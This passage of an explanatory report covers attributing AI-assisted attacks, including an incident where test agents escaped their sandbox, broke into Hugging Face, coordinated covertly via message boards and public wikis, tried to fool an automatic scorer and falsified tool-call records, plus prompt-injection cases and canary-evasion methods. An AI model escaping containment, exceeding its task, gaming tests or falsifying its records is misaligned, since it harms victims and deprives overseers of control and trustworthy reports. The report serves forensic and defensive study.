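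The 13-page report covers each phase of the attack, but it contains no indicators of compromise and doesn't explain why Anthropic blamed China. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some of the reasons in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and the targets fitted the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off, and seemed to stop during a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that he couldn't disclose.

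The working hours and the holiday are weak evidence because they would also fit a private company in China, or somebody imitating one. Overlapping infrastructure could be much stronger evidence, but its value depends on whether other groups could have used the same servers, which outsiders can't check. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said China does not support hacking.

Security researchers objected to the lack of indicators in Anthropic's report. The Stack quotes a specialist who writes as djnn and said such reports normally include domain names, file fingerprints, network addresses and the attackers' tools. Anthropic's report had none of these. The Stack contrasted it with a report the security company Volexity had published a month earlier on UTA0388, another suspected Chinese group, which did include indicators. Volexity also explained why it had concluded that the group was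 using language models. It relied on the combination of nonsensical decisions, pace and variety in the campaigns, since no single clue was conclusive.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic's report gave outsiders little they could verify. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Sharing them may help defenders find other victims, but it doesn't let the public judge the attribution.

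Tiffany Saade, a researcher at the technology company Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group would have had its own private models, and that using a major American one made detection likely. She suggested that the attackers wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. She still attributes the attack to Beijing, but the choice of an American model would also fit a false flag. The undisclosed evidence may rule that out.

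### Distillation by Chinese laboratories

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, the company accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to do this with Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges and claimed high confidence for each of the three attributions, on somewhat different evidence:

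- DeepSeek, more than 150,000 exchanges: many accounts had identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic traced them to specific researchers from information attached to the requests.
- Moonshot, more than 3.4 million: information attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff.
- MiniMax, more than 13 million: request information and infrastructure pointed to the company, and the timing matched its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

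In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which is stronger evidence than another clue from Anthropic's logs. Anthropic shared technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. It didn't publish the request data, the addresses or the names of the researchers, so the public knows what kinds of evidence Anthropic had but can't examine it.

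Asianet Newsable reported that none of the three companies had issued a statement countering the claims. Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in June 2026. Alibaba hadn't answered a request for comment when the Chinese newspaper Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and the accusation an attempt to hold back China's development.

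After US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce responded in the summer that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers also pointed to the lack of evidence.

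Part of the disagreement is about two different claims. A provider's logs can show who sent requests to Claude, and prompts asking for thousands of examples of written-out reasoning strongly suggest that somebody is collecting training data. But the logs don't show how much the answers contributed to a finished model such as Kimi K3.

### When several customers share the same accounts

By September 2026 Anthropic had accused seven Chinese companies and reported far larger numbers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. According to the report, the companies reached Claude through resellers that ran thousands of fake accounts, and some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An analyst who attributed every request from those accounts to one organisation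 would have mistaken three companies for one, as in the invented example of the rented relay.

Prompts can also mislead investigators. Anthropic found that Moonshot had been forwarding some of its customers' requests to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as if they came from its own model, Kimi. Over ten days it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One user, whom Anthropic thought was probably affiliated with the Chinese army, had asked for an analysis of surveillance footage of one person. From the request alone, an investigator might have concluded that the army was using a fraudulent Claude account, when the user believed the request was going to Kimi.

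A company can also be absent from the logs. SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through intermediaries. SenseTime could use those transcripts to help train a model without sending Claude any requests.

Anthropic now publishes some indicators, such as network addresses and domains, which answers part of the earlier criticism. It also separates what it knows from what it doesn't. For example, it traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency through their shared hosting, but said it could not confirm which customers had paid for the articles.

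### When a model writes the code and keeps the hours

The 2018 US guide treats attackers' habits as the most important evidence because habits are harder to change than tools. When attackers use an AI model, many of those habits are now the model's. Programmers can be recognised by how they name variables, arrange lines and structure calculations. In 2015 a team led by Aylin Caliskan used such features to identify a program's author from among 1,600 candidates 94% of the time. The team had nine sample programs from each candidate, all written for programming contests.

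When a language model writes a program, the program's style mostly identifies the model. In a 2025 study, Tamas Bisztray and colleagues trained a classifier on C programs written by language models. It correctly identified which of five models wrote a program 95% of the time and distinguished GPT-4.1's code from GPT-4o's about 98% of the time. An investigator may therefore be able to establish that a particular model wrote the malware, but that model may have millions of users. The finding is most useful as a reason to ask the provider for its logs. Like Caliskan's team, Bisztray and colleagues used a fixed list of candidates, and the real author of malware may not be on such a list.

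Language mistakes become rarer too, because a model can write fluent phishing emails in almost any language. Some operators also hide signs that they used a model. According to Anthropic, a Russian-speaking operator who produced propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic told Claude to remove its usual formatting so that the text wouldn't look machine-written.

Technical skill used to help analysts distinguish a state group from an amateur. Anthropic reviewed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that how well people organised the model's work now separated high-risk from low-risk actors better than technical skill did. Its September report describes a lone French-speaking activist who got inside at least 14 organisations, which would previously have suggested a team. For a month, the activist used only stolen access keys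 and mixed the requests with those of the keys' owners, so the provider's records initially pointed to the owners.

Working hours are also becoming less informative. In the 2025 espionage campaign, people still had to review Claude's findings and approve each major step, which is probably why the operators' office hours were visible in the logs. A group that Anthropic traced to Changsha, in southern China, ran 13 data-collection agents on a schedule, and some of its work continued while the operators were away. The times when those agents were active reflect the schedule rather than the operators' waking hours.

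Attackers still reveal who they are. Anthropic identified two members of the Changsha group as undergraduates at a local university, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at a security company. It also found that the group's automated tools searched for targets worldwide, but its hands-on intrusions were all against victims in China. An analyst who saw only the foreign government targets would probably have taken the group for a conventional espionage unit.

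### Linking attacks on different agents

Attacks on AI agents can be so scattered that nobody notices they are related. Suppose a coding agent reads a review with a hidden instruction to send out a secret login key, and its safety filter blocks the attempt. Minutes later, reworded versions reach a customer-support agent and a data-analysis agent run by other teams, so each team sees only one failed attack.

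Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, propose linking such attacks at a proxy, a server that all of the organisation's agents send their traffic through. It can record the prompts, the order of the tool calls, whether each call succeeded, and the timing. For every pair of sessions, their method calculates

score = 0.6 × similarity of tool use + 0.4 × similarity of wording

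Two sessions with similar tool use (0.8) but different wording (0.3) would score 0.60, while two with similar wording (0.9) but different tool use (0.2) would score 0.48. The researchers chose the weights using calibration data and gave timing a weight of zero.

The researchers tested the method on 2,000 artificial sessions, of which 70% were ordinary work, 15% were one-off attacks, and 15% belonged to campaigns. They adapted the ordinary work from two existing sets of tests for agents. Language models generated the attacks by playing 36 invented attackers, each with a writing style, a timing pattern and preferred tools. Twenty-four of the attackers ran campaigns and 12 made the one-off attacks. The main measure, AUC, is the probability that a pair of sessions from the same campaign scores higher than a pair from different campaigns. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

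The researchers also ran a harder test on newly generated sessions, in which each attacker wrote in two styles and many attackers shared each style. They checked whether the method could match one attacker's sessions across styles and tell apart attackers who wrote alike.

| Method | Main test | Same attacker in different styles |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use and wording combined | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Tool use alone | 0.78 | 0.69 |
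| Wording alone | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Timing alone | 0.56 | not reported |
| Best filter designed for single sessions | 0.52 | not reported |
| Best language model acting as judge | 0.51 | not reported |

In the harder test, attribution by wording did much worse than guessing because it linked attackers who shared a style. An attacker could therefore frame another group by copying its phrasing, much as the makers of Olympic Destroyer copied a header. Attribution by tool use did better, probably because an attacker has to call certain tools to carry out an attack.

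Much of the score in the main test also came from differences between types of attack. When only attacks of the same type were compared, the AUC fell to 0.60. Disguising wording, timing and tool order together only reduced the original score from 0.82 to 0.81, but Park and colleagues didn't test an attacker who could see the scores and adjust to them. The AUC was between 0.66 and 0.71 on sessions from real agent software, including OpenClaw, but those attacks were also staged.

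A score of 0.82 is useful for deciding what to examine first, but it is much too low to justify treating every high-scoring pair as a link. The 2,000 sessions form 1,999,000 pairs, so a threshold that wrongly linked only 1% of them would create about 20,000 false links. Park and colleagues recommend using the scores to rank groups of sessions for an analyst to review and never using them to block anyone automatically.

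The method also needs a single organisation that can see all the traffic. Two companies attacked by the same person would have to compare their users' prompts, which may contain private information and reveal an employee's writing habits. Park and colleagues want the method tested on real attacks that investigators have already linked by other means, such as shared servers, before anyone relies on it.

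## What changes when the intruder is itself an AI agent?

In the campaigns described so far, people chose the targets even when a model did most of the work, but no person chose the target of the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, and some of the test agents escaped their sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help them cheat on the test.

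This attack involved hundreds of agents and two models, and the company behind it didn't yet know its own test was responsible. An investigator who follows a chain of relays, as in Lin's example, expects to find a person at a keyboard at the end.

### What the victim could work out

Hugging Face, which uses a language model to sort its security alerts, detected the intrusion itself from a combination of signals. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the intruder got in through a malicious dataset, which made the programs that process uploaded datasets run the intruder's code. Over a weekend the intruder collected credentials and spread to several other parts of the company's systems.

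Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events from a swarm of short-lived machines, and it judged that the intruder was an agent built on a tool for security research. But it didn't know which model the agent used. It might have been a hosted model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed, in which case the provider would have account records, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without a provider keeping such records.

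Language models could read the events much faster than people, so Hugging Face first tried leading commercial ones. Their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

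*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later and fuller reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions, in about 6,280 groups, between 9 and 13 July. Much of the detail came from a relay, an application that a cloud company's customer had left open to the public. The agents had worked from it, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs while stopping the intrusion, then matched them with its own. Victims rarely get a relay's records so quickly.

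In hindsight, the best clue to the operator was what the intruder took. The only customer content it opened was five datasets whose names suggested ExploitGym and CyberGym, two tests of hacking skill for AI systems. Few people have a reason to steal the answers to such a test, and a company testing its own models is an obvious candidate. But that clue would still have left several possible companies, any of which could have denied involvement.

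### How the two inquiries met

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had exposed its data. OpenAI's technical report dates the contact to 17 July, while *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, dates it to 16 July.

On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity around an internal server that supplies software packages to its agents. Staff traced the activity to a run of ExploitGym but saw no connection with Hugging Face. The next day they went through files from an account at another company, which the report calls Organization 1. The agents had been using this account to store stolen material, including Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again, this time so that it could cancel the credentials.

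Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. Its investigators had also found the hostname of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account. Two unrelated intruders might steal the same credentials, and the Organization 1 account's login details were publicly exposed, so others could have used it. The package server's hostname is much harder to explain if the intruder had no connection to OpenAI. OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July.

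The alert that started this came from the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems, which the company says played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had attacked only Hugging Face, OpenAI might have found out much later. By 19 July the intrusion had been over for six days. The outcome also depended on the culprit's willingness to come forward, and a criminal who found the same files would probably not have written to the victim.

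After that, attribution meant starting from a known culprit and identifying the victims. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident. They used one as a relay and one for storage, and only read data from the other two. OpenAI promised to notify the services' owners, some of whom might otherwise never have found out.

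OpenAI also found two earlier episodes involving Hugging Face. On 13 May, an agent in training used somebody's exposed access token to look for a missing file there. On 26 May, other agents found six exposed tokens, used them to create a repository, and set up a small web application there. OpenAI has no evidence connecting these episodes to the July break-in, which came from a different kind of work.

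An outside analyst with the records of all three incidents would probably have grouped them together, since they had the same victim and involved the same kind of exposed token. They did have the same operator. But analysts who group incidents usually also assume an adversary with a continuing plan, and here separate runs of related models may have produced similar ideas.

### Which agents did it, and why?

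OpenAI then let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, examine what the agents had done. Both organisations study risks from AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the six days they spent at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them went on to take part in the attack.

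The agents signed their messages with names they had given themselves, often based on their test tasks. Because a signature alone is weak evidence of who wrote a message, the researchers took a random sample of 100 messages and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running with reduced safeguards.

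With these records, the researchers could attribute individual steps of the attack to particular agents. An agent called 38148c posted working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and found the malicious-dataset method early the next day. That afternoon, an agent called JAN183411 got commands running on Hugging Face's servers, and it became an important coordinator. Few investigations of human hackers get this far. But an agent's name identifies only one run of a model, and most of the runs behind the attack had ended within a day or so.

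Orders can be traced in the same way. The researchers estimate that one agent issued about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents they picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with it. So an agent in the attack may have been following another agent's orders, and that other agent had received no instruction to attack anybody.

The transcripts also changed the explanation of the motive. Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's first statement said the same. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the agents' reasoning that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many agents were already convinced that their own tasks were impossible. The five datasets fit both explanations, and someone with only the victim's logs couldn't have chosen between them.

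Most of these transcripts lack a little of the agent's activity, however, and the researchers had to reconstruct the times of individual actions. In about 7% of transcripts, an agent had successfully falsified the record of one of its own tool calls. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious experiments meant to deceive the scorer, but they can't rule out subtler falsifications.

The transcripts were also far too long for people to read, so the researchers relied on about $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, whereas Hugging Face had a model from an uninvolved developer. Sol made errors that the researchers didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The researchers noticed no deliberate deception but aren't confident that they would have.

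### Traces on public websites

OpenAI's agents also left public traces. On 4 September, four researchers who call themselves the Nightingale collective reported that agents had used DSEWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for programmers, as a message board. The researchers had set out to find whether other AI agents had left evidence online. To narrow the search, they asked a language model, Kimi K3, what kinds of website such agents might be able to write on, and its suggestions included early wikis.

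Willison (2026) gives a timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Agents posted test links on a related wiki on 11 May and began leaving lists of links on DSEWiki on 24 May. A moderator took them for spam and cleaned them up on 2 June. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, mostly to share answers to timed research questions. When the moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, the agents made backup copies with names beginning with "ZZZ". The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst in early July.

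The site's own records contained several clues to the operator. TechSpot lists the main ones and noted that nobody had independently confirmed the attribution. Each clue has another possible explanation:

| Clue | Other explanation |
|---|---|
| About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OAIResearchMar26 | Anyone can type a name |
| Traffic came from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service | Anyone can rent a machine there |
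| ChatGPT requested pages from the site | Any ChatGPT user can ask it to open a page |
| Visitors from OpenAI's network addresses came, and the activity then stopped | Staff might have found the site by chance, but the timing would be a remarkable coincidence |

The last clue is the strongest because a hoaxer would find it hard to arrange. The names are the weakest because planting them would have been as easy as copying the header in Olympic Destroyer. They also don't give a reliable count of the agents. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports 3,700 different self-given names over six weeks, but an agent could have used several names, and two agents could have picked the same one.

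Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI acknowledged the incident only after Reuters published the story, and didn't say when it had learned of it. Reuters' sources said that officials had known for weeks. The moderator could see most of the evidence in June, but the public attribution came more than three months after the first posts on DSEWiki.

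Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a German AI researcher, then gave the published posts to his own AI agent and had it search the web for the same odd names and repeated phrases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that he and other volunteers had linked likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most of the finds consisted of only a few posts. The volunteers could read them but mostly couldn't tell who had been running the agents, and much of the evidence remained unconfirmed.

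Names and phrases became weaker evidence once the Nightingale group published them, because a prankster could copy them, as could an agent that had read the coverage. A matching post is therefore much stronger evidence if the website's own records date it to June than if it appeared after 4 September. As with malware written by a model, similar wording doesn't identify who was running the agents.

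The content of an agent's task is better evidence for attribution than its style. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites in which agents worked together on one question about cancer statistics in Iowa. A university's public page of visitor statistics had also recorded tens of thousands of requests from agents, including their database queries. The agents had no reason to fake such a record. The researchers think these agents were a different swarm from the one that attacked Hugging Face, because these agents had permission to read the web.

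### The RubyGems packages

In the same weeks, someone used RubyGems, a public library of software packages for the Ruby programming language, to store and pass on text, much as the wiki agents did. *GemStuffer Campaign Abuses RubyGems as Exfiltration Channel Targeting UK Local Government* (Edwards, 2026) reported on 13 May that new accounts had published more than 100 junk packages containing data copied from the websites of British local councils.

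OpenSourceMalware counted 2,539 later reports of similar packages and called them a copycat campaign. OSV's *MAL-2026-7568* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists one named "chatoaifetch177855509941" as malicious. The letters "oai" are a common abbreviation for OpenAI and also appear in the names of some wiki agents. If the first ten digits are read as a Unix timestamp (a count of seconds since 1970), they give 12 May 2026, the day before Edwards' report.

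This is suggestive, but it isn't enough to attribute GemStuffer to OpenAI's agents. The similarities are the dates, the interest in public data and the use of somebody else's website for storage. A scraper run by a person could produce all of them, and anyone can put "oai" in a package name. Edwards wrote two months before OpenAI disclosed anything about its agents. OpenAI's technical report does mention a Ruby package, but the agents put that one in the Organization 1 account in July and used it against OpenAI's own package server. The sign-up and login records of the RubyGems accounts would be a much better test.

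### Marking what the agent reads

In the Hugging Face case, a few distinctive strings turned up on both sides by luck. *Who Owns This Agent?* proposes a way to create such matches on purpose, called a canary protocol. A canary is a distinctive piece of content that the agent picks up where it is doing harm and carries into the provider's logs:

1. An authorised body, such as the police or a website's abuse team, places the canary where the agent will read it.
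2. It notes the time at which the agent read it.
3. It sends the canary and a narrow time window to the providers that might be hosting the model.
4. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in that window and finds the accounts whose sessions contain the canary.

The search takes place inside the provider, so the authority doesn't see other customers' conversations. If the agent answers messages, the authority can send it the canary. Otherwise it has to guess where the agent will go next, for example to the next computer in a network it is working through, and leave the canary there. If the guess is wrong, the agent doesn't read the canary and the search finds nothing, but this doesn't incriminate anybody.

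The simplest canary is lexical, meaning an exact string such as a random reference number or an unusual filename. In the researchers' tests, a text search recovered every such string that reached the model. Strings can be lost before then, because many agents first summarise web pages or strip out parts of them. Visible text and filenames survived better than hidden fields.

An operator who wants to avoid identification can have another program rephrase everything before the model sees it, which destroys any exact string planted in the text. The researchers therefore propose semantic canaries, features of meaning or style such as the mood of a caller or the layout and purpose of a web page. Many sessions contain an angry caller, so one feature is not enough to identify anyone. Instead, the authority makes a long list of features, secretly picks a few, and works them into the text. A session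 counts as a match if the provider's classifier finds enough of them.

Suppose the list has 30 features, the authority plants five, and three are enough for a match. The operator escapes only by removing at least three of the five. An operator who knows the list but not which five were planted has an even chance of escaping by removing 15 of the 30 at random. To be certain of escaping, the operator would have to remove 28, and the agent needs these features to do its work.

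The researchers tested this on conversations, web pages and staged hacking exercises, with five planted features each time. In the table, "rephrasing" means that the operator rewrote everything without knowing the list of features. "Targeted rewriting" means that the operator knew the list and replaced every listed feature it found.

| Material, and features needed for a match | Found, no evasion | Found after rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked material wrongly matched |
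|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations, 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises, 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Web pages withstand rewriting best because they repeat their purpose in headings, menus and text. A short message may express a feature only once, so a single change removes it. However, in a separate test with nine planted features, targeted rewriting doubled the length of the messages and lost more than a quarter of their names and numbers. An operator could instead discard every input that contains too many features from the list, but at the settings tested this meant discarding 84% of ordinary conversations and 46% of ordinary web pages.

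False matches are the more serious problem for an investigator. If a hypothetical 100,000 conversations were active in the window, a false-match rate of 1.5% would produce 1,500 wrong matches alongside the right one. When a match required six of nine planted features, the rate was 0.2%, which would still produce 200 wrong matches. That search also found only 79% of the marked conversations.

If the authority repeated the test later with a new set of features, the expected number of wrong matches would fall from 200 to 0.4, because an unrelated session would match both times with a probability of 0.2% × 0.2%. The chance of finding the right session twice would be about 62%. These estimates hold only if the two tests are independent, which they may not be if one customer runs thousands of similar conversations. A shortlist could justify a closer look at an account, but a single semantic match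 shouldn't lead to an accusation.

The measurements are also preliminary. The conversations were synthetic, and the false-match rate for hacking exercises comes from 150 sessions. The marked web pages and exercises were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made the features easier to detect.

The protocol doesn't work when the agent's operator runs the model on their own computers, a possibility Hugging Face couldn't rule out on 16 July. It also depends on a provider that keeps logs, searches them honestly and doesn't warn the customer. In the Hugging Face case, the agents were run by the provider itself rather than by a customer, so a search of customer accounts might have missed them.

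Even so, a lexical search might have shortened the four days between the disclosure and the match. Any long enough string that the agent read can serve as a canary, even if nobody planted it, provided that it was unique at the time. Hugging Face's servers had been returning machine names and file contents to the agents for days. If the large AI companies, or any one of them, had had a procedure for answering such requests, Hugging Face could have sent a few of those strings with the times attached.

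### "The agent did it"

One objection to naming an agent or a model is that it takes attention away from the people who set it up. The record of the months before the break-in strongly supports this objection.

OpenAI ran the tests with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' maximum capabilities. According to its technical report, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The company had trained the main model for persistence, and in some training runs the model had earned rewards for cheating. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led staff to a test run that was misusing the package server, and they advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of the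 server. They took it offline, blocked the routes they knew about, and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again on 8 July.

OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It later found that the test conditions had a large effect. When it repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by more than a factor of 100 in some comparisons.

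But treating the agents as mere tools would also be wrong. Their instructions were to use one particular flaw in the target program, and nobody asked them to attack another company. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds, and joined in because they thought it would help the others. Correcting only the network settings would leave that tendency in place.

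Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* distinguishes what the models did, what the surrounding system permitted, and what Hugging Face confirmed. An investigator needs different evidence for each: transcripts for the models' actions, configuration files and records of staff decisions for the system, and the victim's logs for the damage. Schneier compares the case to the Morris worm, an experiment that escaped onto the internet in 1988 and led to its author's conviction, and asks why nobody is charging OpenAI. The technical evidence doesn't settle that question of legal liability.

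There is much less evidence about the people than about the agents. The outside researchers could examine the agents' reasoning, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the training that produced the behaviour and the quality of its response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although the researchers say the text notes every important removal. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such researchers have access only at OpenAI's discretion and want to stay on good terms with it. The account of who saw which warning and what they decided therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

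## Which records would make attribution possible, and what do they cost?

Hugging Face and OpenAI could match their evidence because both companies had logs that went back far enough. Most incidents have no second set of logs, and some of the best evidence about an AI system lasts less than a second. Somebody therefore has to decide before an incident which records to keep.

### What disappears first

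Investigators of ordinary computers copy the most short-lived evidence first. They copy a machine's memory before its disk, for example, because switching it off wipes the memory. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order of volatility for AI systems, with nine layers:

| Layer, most short-lived first | What destroys it | What it takes to capture it |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the AI chip's memory | The next request, or the next step of the same one | Special tools installed beforehand |
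| The exact text the model received | The end of the request | Logging on the server |
| Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Delivery | A recording already running |
| Working memory of the server and agent software | A restart | A memory copy, which current tools read poorly |
| Logs | Their expiry date | Logging switched on |
| Retrieval store | Every edit or re-indexing | Dated copies |
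| The agent's saved actions and notes | Later sessions | Software that saves them |
| Model weights | Replacement by a new version | Access to the provider's files |
| Training data and its history | Very little | Access to the developer's files |

Investigators should first collect the accessible evidence that will disappear soonest, even if the training data would explain more. A company whose assistant has misbehaved should therefore save the logs and the retrieval store before it restarts the server or deletes a suspicious document.

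The order is only a guide, because logs that a provider deletes after 30 days disappear sooner than a retrieval store that nobody edits for a year.

### A full log of what the agent read and did

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses a flaw called EchoLeak to show what public accounts leave out. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and the published advisories describe the attack, but outsiders can't tell whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a request from the user or recognised it as hostile and obeyed anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's written reasoning and the history of changes to Copilot's defences.

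Ezell and colleagues recommend storing the inputs and outputs of every component, because the fault may be in a filter or in the code that assembles the prompt. They also recommend recording each tool's state before and after the agent uses it, such as the contents of a shopping cart, and whether the agent got access through the user's login, the developer's login or an account it created itself. These records help establish whether there was an attack, what the immediate cause was and where the harmful text came in. The access record also helps identify the account.

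*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can technically satisfy a record-keeping requirement and still not support a legal finding. For example, an entry that reads "payment approved" doesn't show that a person supervised the payment. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a security standard from OWASP, a non-profit group, that would also require the entry to record who approved the action, when, with what details and with what result.

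*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that when several agents share a task, no single log contains the whole decision. Investigators have to combine logs from different agents, clocks and organisations. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says current audit methods don't allow for this because they assume one application and one transaction. If one company's clock is two minutes slow, the combined log may show a payment before the instruction that caused it. A reference number that stays with the task from agent to agent would avoid this, but every organisation involved would have to pass it on.

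### Making a log hard to rewrite

An intruder with administrator rights can edit an ordinary log, but a hash chain makes such edits detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character changes. The example log below has three entries, with invented fingerprints that are much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | The computer takes the fingerprint of | Result |
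|---|---|---|
| 1. 09:00, agent reads invoice 17 | Entry 1 | a3f1 |
| 2. 09:01, agent pays account 4402 | a3f1 and entry 2 | 7c09 |
| 3. 09:02, agent deletes invoice 17 | 7c09 and entry 3 | e284 |

Suppose an intruder changes the account number in entry 2. The fingerprint of that entry is no longer 7c09, so anyone who recalculates the chain will notice, unless the intruder also recalculates the fingerprints of entries 2 and 3, which takes a fraction of a second. The chain is therefore useful only if someone else holds a recent fingerprint. If the server sends its latest fingerprint to another organisation every five minutes, the intruder can secretly rewrite at most five minutes of entries. The other organisation receives only fingerprints, so it learns nothing about the contents of the entries.

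A hash chain shows that nobody has altered an entry since the computer wrote it, but the entry may have been false from the start. If the logging software had received one of the tool-call records that OpenAI's agents falsified, a chain would have preserved the false record. The software that carries out the tool calls should therefore write the log where the agent can't change it.

### Recording which system answered

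Investigators also need to know what the system consisted of at the time of the attack. For a retrieval store, the simplest record is a dated copy, but an attacker may plant a document on Monday and remove it on Tuesday, between two weekly copies. A history of every addition, edit and deletion, with the account responsible, is better because it includes both changes and helps investigators find the entry point and the account used. It should also include changes to the index, since re-indexing can change which documents the assistant retrieves even if their text stays the same.

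Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, dated link between an answer and the exact model, settings and retrieval store that produced it. This is not yet standard practice. A provider could attach a signed receipt to every answer, with fingerprints of the weights, the server's configuration, the input and the output. The customer could keep the receipts without learning anything about the weights. During Anthropic's routing bug in August 2025, such receipts would have shown which answers came from the wrong servers.

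A dishonest provider could sign a false receipt. An investigator with a copy of the weights could check the receipt against the recorded answer, using a test like the one Karvonen and colleagues built.

The developer can also fingerprint and sign the training files and save copies of the model during training. The fingerprints would show whether a web page an investigator finds today matches the one the developer downloaded. The saved models help narrow the search for poisoned examples. If a backdoor is missing from the tenth saved model and present in the eleventh, the examples used between them are the obvious place to start, although earlier poisoned examples may have contributed.

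### Credentials and identifiers for agents

When agents share a password, it is hard to tell which one logged in. Each agent therefore needs its own credential, and one that expires after an hour is less useful to a thief. The login record then identifies the agent's session, and the operator's records connect that session to the person who started it.

That works inside one organisation. When an agent visits somebody else's website, the site needs another way to learn who is running it. *Visibility into AI Agents*, a 2024 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, discusses identifiers for agents. A plain name is not enough, as the wiki accounts with "OAI" in their names showed, but a digital signature is much harder to fake. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its web requests in 2025, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, set up a working group on signatures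 for automated visitors.

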